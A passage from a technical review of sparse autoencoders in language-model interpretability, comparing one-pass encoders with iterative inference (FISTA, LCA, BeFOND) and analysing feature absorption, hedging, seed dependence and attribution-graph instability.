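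Sun and colleagues also found that several problems tended to worsen together as sparsity increased, and they attribute this to amortization. The sparsity objective could have the same effect even without amortization, so this pattern alone does not show that amortization is the cause.

Their proposed compromise is the local amortized SAE (LocA-SAE), which groups latents by the angles between them and uses a separate encoder for each group. This takes less computation than optimizing every code separately. According to Vafaii and colleagues, LocA-SAE eliminated dead latents on Gemma but scored lower than a standard SAE at detecting concepts.

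### Learning the dictionary with FISTA

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained dictionaries with iterative inference from the start, using the usual procedure of alternating between computing the codes, here with FISTA, and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, the MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to about 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

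The TopK dictionary was nevertheless a good starting point. Dictionary learning with FISTA raised its MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in 5 rounds, while a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both starting points eventually led to the same result. One could therefore train an SAE first and use iterative inference only for the last part of training, although the advantage disappeared with 5,000 features or more.

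The researchers tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 atoms. They trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets, for tasks such as identifying the topic of a news article. Mean accuracy was 95.79% for dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for the raw activations. FISTA beat TopK on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six.

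FISTA's advantage over TopK is small but consistent. It doesn't show that FISTA handles new combinations of concepts in language, because the training and test texts came from the same distribution. The researchers note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Their classifiers could also combine many latents, so high accuracy doesn't mean any one latent represents a concept.

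Training time with FISTA rises quickly with the size of the dictionary. On artificial data, it was about the same as for an SAE with up to 1,000 features, but reached around 6,000 seconds for the largest problems. The researchers did not find this a practical obstacle for Gemma, though their dictionary there was much smaller than the largest ones in use.

### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues compared a ReLU encoder, a multilayer encoder and the LCA on activations from GPT-2. They measured interpretability automatically with an F1 score for written descriptions of the latents. The score combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of actual activations that the description predicts. The median score was near 0.6 for the ReLU encoder, 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and 0.6 for the LCA.

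The multilayer result suggests that a more powerful encoder can still learn features that people understand. But closing the amortization gap does not seem to be enough to make latents interpretable, since the LCA did not beat the ReLU encoder. Each method learned its own dictionary, so the scores don't separate the effects of inference and learning. A latent can also be easy to describe without corresponding to anything the network uses.

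### BeFOND

In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues published the most extensive test so far of iterative training on a language model. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder and changes both inference and dictionary learning. The name combines "Bernoulli", the distribution of a variable that is either 0 or 1, with "free-energy online natural-gradient dynamics".

In BeFOND, every feature is either present or absent, and the code contains an estimate rᵢ of the probability that feature i is present. Inference adjusts these probabilities to minimize the free energy, which is the expected reconstruction error plus a penalty for departing from each feature's prior probability. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than how much their parameters change.

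If the noise has the same variance s² in every dimension, the inference rule simplifies to

duᵢ/dt = [φᵢᵀx − ½‖φᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢᵀφⱼ) rⱼ] / s² − β(uᵢ − u₀ᵢ), with rᵢ = S(uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the log-odds that feature i is present, u₀ᵢ is its prior value, S is the logistic function from the previous proofs, and β sets the weight of the prior. The sum is the same lateral inhibition as in the LCA, except that each unit inhibits others according to its probability instead of its strength. The last term is a leak that pulls uᵢ toward u₀ᵢ.

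In the rain and sprinkler example, when the roof evidence is neutral, each cause considered alone has log-odds of −0.38, or a probability of 0.41. The overlap of the two causes, divided by the noise variance, is 3.63. At rest, each cause has a probability of 0.229, so it inhibits the other, lowering its log-odds by 3.63 × 0.229 = 0.83. The resulting log-odds of −1.21 correspond to the same probability of 0.229.

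The model has no separate variable for a feature's strength, so it reconstructs the input from the probabilities themselves and has to represent a weak feature in much the same way as an uncertain one. Classical sparse coding does not have this restriction.

The second change is to the learning rule, which in BeFOND corrects for rare features being learned more slowly than common ones. In ordinary gradient descent, an atom changes only when its feature is active, so a feature that occurs in one input out of 10,000 is learned 1,000 times more slowly than one that occurs in one out of ten. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the correction is exact when the average activity inferred for a batch, including how often features occur together, matches what the prior predicts.

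Adam, which is used to train many SAEs, only partly corrects for differences in feature frequency. Suppose there are 16,384 features and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Ordinary gradient descent then takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest error as the fastest. Under simplifying assumptions, the ratio with Adam is still at least 128. These calculations hold the codes fixed, so the advantage they describe does not depend on the encoder.

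### Recovering known features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark on which MP-SAEs had learned poor features. They gradually reduced the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed, which forced the features to overlap more. With 4,096 latents, BeFOND recovered the true directions better than the other methods at every level of overlap. Its score fell only slightly as overlap increased, and it had no dead latents.

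When the lateral interactions were removed from BeFOND, recovery got worse as the overlap increased. Restoring only the suppressive interactions brought back much of the lost performance, while restoring only the excitatory ones activated nearly the whole dictionary without a comparable benefit. These tests are better evidence for explaining away than a comparison with an SAE, because the model and its learning rule otherwise stayed the same. They do not show whether removing inhibition hurt recovery through the final codes or through the dictionary that those codes helped to train.

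In a second setting, the dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. BeFOND again recovered the directions best and was also best at detecting when features were active, including the rarest quarter of them. A version that used natural gradients for both inference and learning recovered more than separately tuned versions with ordinary gradients, and needed fewer updates.

With 4,096 latents, BeFOND, like the MP-SAEs, had too few latents for all the features, yet it recovered more than the one-pass encoders did. A shortage of latents therefore does not make every kind of iterative inference harmful, and features missing from the dictionary may not fully explain why MP-SAEs failed on this benchmark. Their greedy choice of atoms may be part of the problem, or BeFOND's prior and learning rule may protect it from the effects of the shortage.

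The post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, about using an AI agent to develop better SAEs, may describe another case of iterative refinement on artificial data, though this case is less clear. In the comments, a reader praises the F1 score and compares the method to a slight refinement of the initial encoding. The respondent agrees that this could work during training too. The exchange does not establish how much of the improvement came from the refinement.

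### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The language-model tests used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK and another iterative model on 50 million tokens each. They also evaluated the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Google had trained the one with the smallest dictionary on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion.

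In one test, sparse probing with a single latent, the researchers averaged accuracy over 113 tasks. The other test was RAVEL, which measures whether changing latents can alter one attribute in the model's output without altering others. For example, an edit might change the country the model associates with a city but not the language. The RAVEL score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same.

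| Method, with 524,288 latents | Training tokens | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-pass SAE with the same budget | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka BatchTopK) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Mean-field model | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND's advantage was larger on RAVEL than on probing. It scored higher than BatchTopK on both parts of the RAVEL average, changing the intended attribute more often (0.800 against 0.719) and preserving the other attributes better (0.854 against 0.776).

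BeFOND's advantage in probing depended on dictionary size. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, its accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK each gained only about 0.006. With 16,384 latents, Matryoshka BatchTopK must therefore have scored about 0.768, nearly the same as BeFOND. When the classifiers could use five latents, the methods differed less at all sizes.

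The mean-field model's results suggest that iteration does not account for the whole gain. Like BeFOND, the model computes probabilities iteratively with the same independence approximation, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. It used 20 inference steps, twice as many as BeFOND, and still scored lower than the best one-pass SAEs on both tests, so iterative inference was not enough to produce good features. The model may also have been a weak baseline, since its RAVEL scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.029, against 0.001 for BeFOND).

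### Whitening and training budgets

Before training the models in their main comparison, Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations, transforming them to have the same variance in every direction. Raw activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an SAE trained on them can reduce its error most by reconstructing the high-variance directions. After whitening, directions that originally had little variance count as much as the others. Whitening also changes the angles between feature directions, and therefore how much overlap inference has to resolve.

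The one-pass SAEs with the same 50-million-token budget used the same whitened data, so whitening cannot by itself explain why BeFOND beat them, though it could still help one method more than another. The Gemma Scope SAEs kept their original preprocessing, so the comparison with them does not separate the effects of whitening, architecture and training.

The training budget is also small, at 50 million tokens for 524,288 latents, or fewer than 100 tokens per latent. A one-pass SAE of that size also has to learn an encoder matrix with about 1.2 billion weights, while BeFOND has no such matrix. The small budget therefore favors a method that learns quickly, especially one designed to learn rare features faster. The results are weaker evidence about which method would be better after much longer training.

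The results for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs partly answer this objection. BeFOND matched their probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used to train them, and scored higher on both tests after 50 million. More data alone evidently did not bring them up to BeFOND's level. But no one-pass SAE in the comparison had both whitened activations and billions of training tokens, so the combination might still narrow the gap.

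BeFOND also uses more computation per training token, because it repeats its inference steps for every input and its dictionary update is more computationally demanding. Training on fewer tokens therefore doesn't reduce computation proportionally. A comparison at equal computing time would show whether needing fewer tokens makes up for the extra computation on each one.

A further experiment could separate the two changes in BeFOND by combining its dictionary update with a one-layer encoder on the same whitened activations. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Picozzi that applies a related correction to the dictionary of a TopK SAE, but did not include it in their comparison on Gemma.

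Their results on Gemma come from one layer of one model, and the paper is too recent for independent replication. The evidence in this field also comes from overlapping groups. David Klindt co-wrote the papers by O'Neill, Barin-Pacela and Vafaii and their colleagues, and David Chanin helped create SynthSAEBench and co-wrote the BeFOND paper. Vafaii and colleagues have released their code, data and trained models, so other researchers can repeat the tests with different layers, preprocessing and training budgets.

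## Which distortions of features come from the encoder

BeFOND changed both inference and dictionary learning, so we can't tell from its better scores which known faults of SAE features come from the encoder. For each fault, we can ask whether it would remain if we replaced the encoder with exact inference. By this test, the encoder causes the false activations for φ3 in the tied ReLU case, because the LCA removes them. The LCA still shrinks strengths, so shrinkage doesn't come from the encoder.

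A full test needs exact inference during training as well. The tests with new feature combinations showed that swapping the encoder afterward does not correct the atoms. If a fault appears even in the best dictionary with the best codes, it comes from the objective, the number of atoms or the data. In small cases, we can work out the best dictionary by hand.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption can turn off the latent for a general feature. For example, a latent for words that start with S may be inactive for "short" because the atom of a more specific latent already includes the S direction. Absorption affected SAEs both with and without matching pursuit.

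Let p be the direction of the general feature (the parent) and c the direction of the specific one (the child). The two are perpendicular unit vectors, and c never occurs without p. The possible inputs are then p and p + c, and both dictionaries in the table reconstruct them exactly.

| Dictionary | Code for p | Sum of strengths | Code for p + c | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
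| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has a lower penalty and uses one active atom instead of two. No other dictionary of unit-length atoms can have a lower penalty, because the atoms' strengths must add up to at least the length of the input they reconstruct, which is 1 for p and 1.41 for p + c. Absorption is therefore the best solution even with exact inference.

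The LCA also produces the absorbed code from this dictionary, whose two atoms overlap by 0.71. With λ = 0.1 and the input p + c, the second unit outputs 1.31 and inhibits the first by 0.93. This leaves the first unit with a state of 0.07, below the threshold. Explaining away, which removed false matches in the three-atom example, here turns off the latent for a feature that is present.

A one-layer encoder with untied weights can do the same. The encoder row p − c has a match of 1 with p and 0 with p + c, so the first latent turns off whenever the child is present. A tied encoder cannot do this, because p matches both inputs equally. More flexible inference can thus make absorption easier. This fits the earlier test on Gemma, in which SAEs with matching pursuit scored much worse on absorption than one-pass SAEs.

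In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved that absorption can develop gradually. They gave the second atom the direction c + δp and the first latent the row p − δc, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the strengths for p + c add up to 2 − δ, so each small increase in δ lowers the loss. Their second atom grows longer as δ increases, but if we hold its length at 1, the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

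They confirmed this with an SAE that had four latents for four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the child occurred only with the parent, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Because the features are perpendicular, the amortization gap cannot explain this result. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a similar problem with 12 features. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent's latent dropped to 0.67 instead of turning off.

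Dorrell found more generally that when the dictionary and codes are optimal, no latent is active only while another particular latent is active. Absorption meets this condition by replacing "dog" and "labrador" with "labrador" and "dog, but not a labrador", which never occur together.

Dorrell then tested an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Some pairs did violate the condition on French text, German text or computer code, which differ from the SAE's training text. In French, for example, a latent for loan words was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. The absence of nested latents on the training text therefore does not show that the network lacks hierarchies.

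### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

In one SAE for layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive for "short". A latent specific to that word was active instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect after the S direction was removed from its atom.

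They defined the absorption rate as the share of words that were absorbed, among those the probe classified correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent, whose atom is at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

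The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma, because after that the model moves the letter information to a later position in the text.

Sparser SAEs show more absorption, as the calculation predicts, but this is weak evidence about the encoder because changing the sparsity or width also changes what the encoder has to compute. Neither Dorrell nor Chanin and colleagues repeated their language-model tests with iterative inference, so the evidence that absorption would persist comes from the theory and from the small experiment without an amortization gap.

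### Feature splitting and opposite pairs

The lower limit on the sum of strengths also explains feature splitting, such as when a wider SAE replaces a latent for "mathematics" with narrower ones for "algebra" and "geometry". If an input activates two atoms with different directions, a single atom that points in the input's direction can represent it with a smaller sum. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, one optimal solution gives every data point its own atom. Exact inference would not prevent splitting and may even encourage it, since Sun and colleagues found more splitting in a TopK SAE on Gemma when they used non-amortized inference.

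SAEs often contain pairs of latents whose atoms point in opposite directions and which are active on a large share of inputs. Dorrell also derives these pairs from the same objective. For data that vary along a single line, the best non-negative code uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum for more than half of the inputs, and otherwise two latents with opposite atoms. Such a pair can represent one variable that takes both positive and negative values.

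### Feature hedging

Absorption can occur when an SAE has enough latents for every feature. An SAE with too few may instead mix correlated features in one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features. The first feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with the second in 5%, and the second never occurs alone. The trained SAE mixed the second feature into both the latent's atom and its encoder row, at about a quarter of the first feature's weight.

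Hedging comes from minimizing reconstruction error with too few atoms, and it does not require an amortization gap. With one atom of length 1 and no penalty or biases, the best code for these inputs is the raw match, which a tied one-layer encoder computes exactly. The average squared error is 0.05 if the atom is the first feature, and it falls to its minimum of 0.038 if the atom also includes the second feature at 0.24 times the weight of the first. Chanin and colleagues also found that adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum in similar cases.

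The result depends on how the features are correlated. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first, the atom included a negative amount of the second. When the features were positively correlated but could also occur alone, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. An SAE with two latents learned both correlated features correctly.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language-model SAEs by adding 64 latents to an SAE and training it further. If an existing atom had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how far the existing atoms moved along the directions of the new ones, then subtracted the movement expected along random directions. For comparison, they trained an unexpanded copy of the SAE on the same tokens.

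On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any width. In one example, a new latent responded to CSS scripts in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to such scripts.

Matryoshka SAEs show both faults. Each of their smaller dictionaries has to reconstruct the input on its own, which discourages absorption but encourages hedging. Chanin and colleagues changed the loss so that each smaller dictionary had about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This improved several measures on Gemma, including sparse probing. Because the encoder architecture stayed the same, the result is further evidence that the objective is a major cause of both faults.

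These experiments did not include iterative inference, but Dorrell's theory covers a case of hedging with optimal codes. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the atom for "dog" has to include some of the labrador direction. BeFOND recovers features better when there are too few latents, which suggests that the amount of mixing may still depend on the method, although BeFOND's prior and learning rule could also be responsible.

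### Assumptions about patches and scale

The objective can also split a concept across an image. Vision models divide an image into patches and produce an activation vector for each. Mencattini and colleagues observed that SAEs often represent neighboring patches of one object with different atoms and leave holes in the area where a latent should be active. They attribute this partly to a prior under which the codes of different patches are independent.

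The standard objective sums a separate loss for each patch, so the total does not change if we shuffle an image's patches along with their codes. This also holds for exact codes, so replacing the encoder would not by itself coordinate neighboring patches.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each code into a smooth part, which should resemble the codes of neighboring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. They compared it with standard SAEs on artificial images with known features, using 300 matched pairs of runs for each activation function. Spatial-SAE had a higher MCC in every pair with TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% of pairs with JumpReLU, and in 85.7% with ReLU. Its reconstructions were better in every pair with JumpReLU and worse in every other pair.

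Spatial-SAE also has a different encoder, which uses neighboring patches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior. In a better control, Mencattini and colleagues kept the two-part model but removed the spatial terms from its loss. Restoring those terms raised the F1 score for detecting active features by up to 6.9 percentage points.

The best latent for each kind of object was compared with a linear probe on activations from the vision model DINOv2. With TopK, the latents' F1 score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. The main experiments do not include a solver that computes each code separately, so they do not show how many holes come from encoder errors.

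The scale of the input also matters, which is why activations are whitened. Xiao and Wilson trained TopK SAEs on artificial data in which a readout layer had stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. Removing the stretching raised the average similarity between learned and true feature directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they generated the features in the stretched coordinates, removing the stretching made the SAEs worse at recovering them. The encoder architecture was the same throughout, so the differences came from how well the coordinates used in training matched the data.

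### Different features from different training runs

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. When the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across runs. They found this inconsistency in three language models and several types of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

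The L1 objective is convex only when the dictionary is fixed. When an SAE also learns the dictionary, different starting points can lead to different atoms, even if every code is optimal. Sometimes the data do not determine the atoms. For example, if inputs of equal strength point equally often in every direction within a plane, we can rotate the whole dictionary in that plane without changing the average objective.

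Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this kind of ambiguity. They estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Latents likely to reappear carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In artificial data, SAEs could consistently recover the space spanned by a group of features but divide it into different latents in each run.

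These results do not rule out a contribution from the encoder. Researchers could measure it by training dictionaries with iterative inference from several seeds and comparing their consistency with that of SAEs at the same width and sparsity. Dictionary learning with FISTA reached the same result from both starting points in the small test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which is encouraging. But the features in that test were recoverable, and this may not be true of all the features in a language model.

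### Small changes in the input

Even with a fixed dictionary, a small change in the input can greatly change the code. The table shows how the code changes in the three-atom example when the second coordinate of the input rises by 0.02.

| Method | Code for (1, 0.49) | Code for (1, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Tied TopK, k = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.01) |
| Matching pursuit, non-negative | (1, 0.49, 0) | (0.40, 0, 1.01) |
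| Tied ReLU, bias −0.1 | (0.90, 0.39, 0.89) | (0.90, 0.41, 0.91) |
| Sparse coding, very small L1 penalty | (0.63, 0, 0.61) | (0.62, 0, 0.64) |

The first and third atoms match the input almost equally well, so the small change reverses their order, and TopK and matching pursuit select different atoms than before. The ReLU code hardly changes, although it contains a false match, and the exact L1 code also changes smoothly. The jumps therefore come from all-or-nothing selection, and computing the code iteratively does not necessarily remove them. Exact inference with a fixed penalty for each active atom can also jump between two equally good codes.

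In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often such jumps occur in Pythia language models. Li set one active latent to zero in an SAE at one layer, then checked which latents were active in the SAE at the next layer. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed the set of active latents in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent's strength by 10% changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

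When the first latent was set to zero, latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, at least one latent turned on or off in 69% of cases. These latents accounted for only about 5% of the change, because a ReLU output grows gradually from zero.

### Attribution graphs

These jumps matter for attribution graphs, which researchers use to trace how latents at one layer affect those at the next. Each connection estimates how much a small change in one latent's strength would change another latent's pre-activation. The usual graph includes only latents that were active before the change, so it omits any that enter the selection and keeps any that leave it.

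Li proposed a margin graph, which predicts the change in every pre-activation and then applies TopK again. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted change of the code from 0.739 to 0.121. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. For the ReLU pair, the error fell from 0.075 to 0.022.

The margin graph predicted the code better than the usual graph did, but it predicted the model's behavior less accurately. Li used both graphs to predict how removing a latent would change the model's preference for a verb form that agrees with its subject, measured as the difference between the model's scores for the agreeing and non-agreeing forms. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

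Li traced this to the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. When latents enter and leave, the reconstruction can change more than the activation does, and an opposite change in the error cancels the excess. The test kept the old error, so the excess remained. A latent can therefore appear in the new selection more because the SAE represents the activation differently than because the model computes something different.

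Near-ties also make graphs differ between training runs. Li expressed the atoms and encoder rows of one SAE as sparse combinations of those in another, then used these combinations to reconstruct the first SAE's graph. The reconstruction score was 0.85 when all of the second SAE's latents were available, but 0.47 when only its active latents were. Adding the 10% of inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. This test covered one small language model, and all the SAEs had one-pass encoders. A useful next test would compare exact L1 codes with TopK codes on the same dictionaries.

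### Consequences for labels, circuits and steering

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it, so the label depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary. Circuit claims, which describe how latents influence one another, also depend on both. Steering uses only the decoder, because it changes the model's behavior by adding a multiple of an atom to its activations. An encoder error therefore affects steering only if it distorted the atom during training.

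| Fault | Label | Circuit claim | Steering by adding an atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activation from overlap | Includes inputs without the feature | Includes absent features | No direct effect |
| Absorption | Hides exceptions, such as "short" | Misses the general latent's role | The specific atom adds the general feature too |
| Hedging | Describes only the main feature | Mixes the effects of correlated features | Adds part of a correlated feature |
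| Split visual concept | Covers pieces of an object | Divides one concept among latents | May affect only part of the concept |
| Seed dependence | May have no match in another run | May involve different latents in each run | Another run may lack the atom |
| Near-tied selection | Unreliable for weak activations | Latents enter or leave after small changes | No direct effect |

Absorption leaves the general feature's atom intact. In the calculation above, that atom is still p, so steering with it has the intended effect even though the latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain the feature. With hedging, the atom is a mixture of features, so a better encoder would not make it a cleaner steering direction.

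Some interventions also use the encoder, because they remove or replace a latent's activation on a particular input. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma give the wrong first letter for a word by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and giving the latent for a random letter its usual strength. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this substantially shifted the answers on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. The intervention worked better with SAEs that had about 16,000 latents than with those that had 65,000.

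Absorption could explain some of the failures. For "short", the S latent is already inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and the latent specific to that word still supplies the letter. The averages do not show whether the unaffected words were the ones with absorption.

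## Whether the best sparse code is the one the network uses

Even a perfect dictionary and the optimal code for every input would describe only the activations, and the network's later layers might use those activations in some other way. For this reason, some researchers see the weakness of a one-layer encoder as an advantage.

### The case for a simple encoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods before choosing a sparse autoencoder. They chose it because they wanted a method that could scale to billions of activation vectors, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features "which the model itself cannot access".

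They argue that a layer of neurons reads activations much as an SAE's encoder does, by multiplying them by a matrix and applying a simple nonlinearity. If only a more powerful procedure can extract a feature, the layer can't respond to that feature separately. An analyst who uses such a procedure may therefore report structure that is in the activations but that the network never uses.

In the three-atom dictionary, φ3 is a feature of this kind. A unit in the LCA can respond to φ3 while staying silent for φ1 and φ2 at every strength, but no single neuron can. If only one more layer of neurons receives the activations, the LCA makes a distinction that no neuron in that layer makes.

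Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* extends the concern to any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation. Such methods are likely to find "features of the activations", which explain the activations' statistical structure, instead of "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations. A one-layer encoder offers limited protection against this, because it also learns from the activations alone. In the post's comments, the author agrees that the argument is not conclusive.

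The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a feature. In the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a feature is a direction "with a specific function in the model". By that definition, a direction that no part of the network uses is not a feature, however much it helps compress the activations.

### What later layers can compute

The argument for simple encoders is strongest for the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. The activations they decomposed pass through a linear map to the output, with no further layer of neurons. In most language models, later layers can build on what earlier ones compute.

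O'Neill and colleagues call the restriction to simple encoders "overly restrictive" because activations emerge from several rounds of attention and feedforward computation. This reply is weak on its own, since a complicated process can produce structure that later layers ignore. Whether the network uses a sparse code depends on the computation that follows.

A feature that one layer cannot isolate may be available two layers later. In the three-atom example, adding one hidden unit was enough to compute the strength of φ3. If a neuron in the network computes the same thing as that unit and writes its output into an unused direction, the next layer can recover the strength with a linear map.

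Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement learned versions of iterative thresholding, so a language model could in principle recover features that a one-layer encoder misses. Vompa adds that how much language models do this is unknown.

Bricken and colleagues also point out that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so a network can't be solving it. The hardness result doesn't rule out a network running a few steps of something like ISTA or the LCA, though, because these minimize the sum of the atoms' strengths instead of the number of active atoms.

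### Linear representation and linear accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. A network represents features linearly if its activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Φz. The features are linearly accessible if each one has a row wᵢ, called a probe, whose dot product with the activations, wᵢᵀx, is always close to zᵢ. In the three-atom example, the features are represented linearly but are not linearly accessible, because no row isolates φ3.

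Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions M a layer needs to store K features when at most s are active at once. If any decoder is allowed, classical compressed sensing gives a number of dimensions on the order of

s log(K/s)

If every probe must be linear and have an error below ε, they prove that the layer needs at least on the order of

(s²/log s) log(K/s)

and that s² log K is enough, again up to a constant that depends on ε.

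The required M grows with s² because interference from the active features adds up. With up to s active features, each of strength at most 1, the total interference stays below ε if each overlap is below ε/s. Random atoms have overlaps that small once M is on the order of log K/(ε/s)², which equals s² log K/ε².

The proof of the lower limit resembles the earlier rank argument but allows approximate recovery. The matrix WΦ has rank at most M, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem by Alon (2003) shows that if M is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/s. A counting argument then shows that at least 2s other features each disturb the same probe by more than ε/s. At least s of them push it in the same direction, so activating s of these together gives an error above ε.

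Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active:

- Nonlinear recovery: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions
- Linear recovery: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions

They note that a typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, well above what a nonlinear solver needs to recover the features and far below what linear probes need. Such a layer could therefore store features that the solver can recover but the probes cannot.

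However, both figures come from setting unknown constants to 1, so they give a rough scale, not a threshold. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions the first formula gives, which would be about 1,840 here. That formula also assumes that the decoder has the dictionary, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks.

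The main lower limit doesn't cover this example. It requires ε to be greater than √5 s^1.5/√K, which is 2.24 here. Strengths lie between −1 and 1, so a probe that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1. A second theorem covers the example as stated. It assumes features are either present or absent, and each probe only has to distinguish the two cases by comparing its match with a threshold. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, does not improve on this limit.

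### Worst cases and typical inputs

These lower limits require success for every feature and every combination of up to s active features. A network can tolerate some failures, especially on combinations that rarely or never occur.

Vompa instead fixes one combination of active features and draws the dictionary at random. Without noise, every match is within ε of the true strength with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

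M ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2K/δ)

The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to s instead of s². But in the example with a million features, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure still require about 15,300 dimensions, not much below 20,000. The number stays high because a single error among a million matches counts as a failure.

If a few errors are acceptable, a linear readout would be nearly good enough in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, only a fifth of the 20,000 dimensions. Suppose that 100 random features are active at strength 1. The interference in each match then has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and a threshold of 0.7 lets through about four false features and misses about three of the 100.

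Weak features are much harder to read. A threshold of 0.3 would catch a feature of that strength about half the time, but it would also let through roughly 27,000 false ones. Iterative inference is therefore most likely to add weak features and features with close competitors. Weak features also tend to affect the network's output less, so it is harder to show that the network uses them.

The fact that a feature is linearly accessible does not prove that the network uses it either. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, so it probably does more than extract features one by one. A large SAE has far more latents than that layer has neurons, so a one-layer encoder can also detect features that no neuron reads individually.

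### Different error measures, different codes

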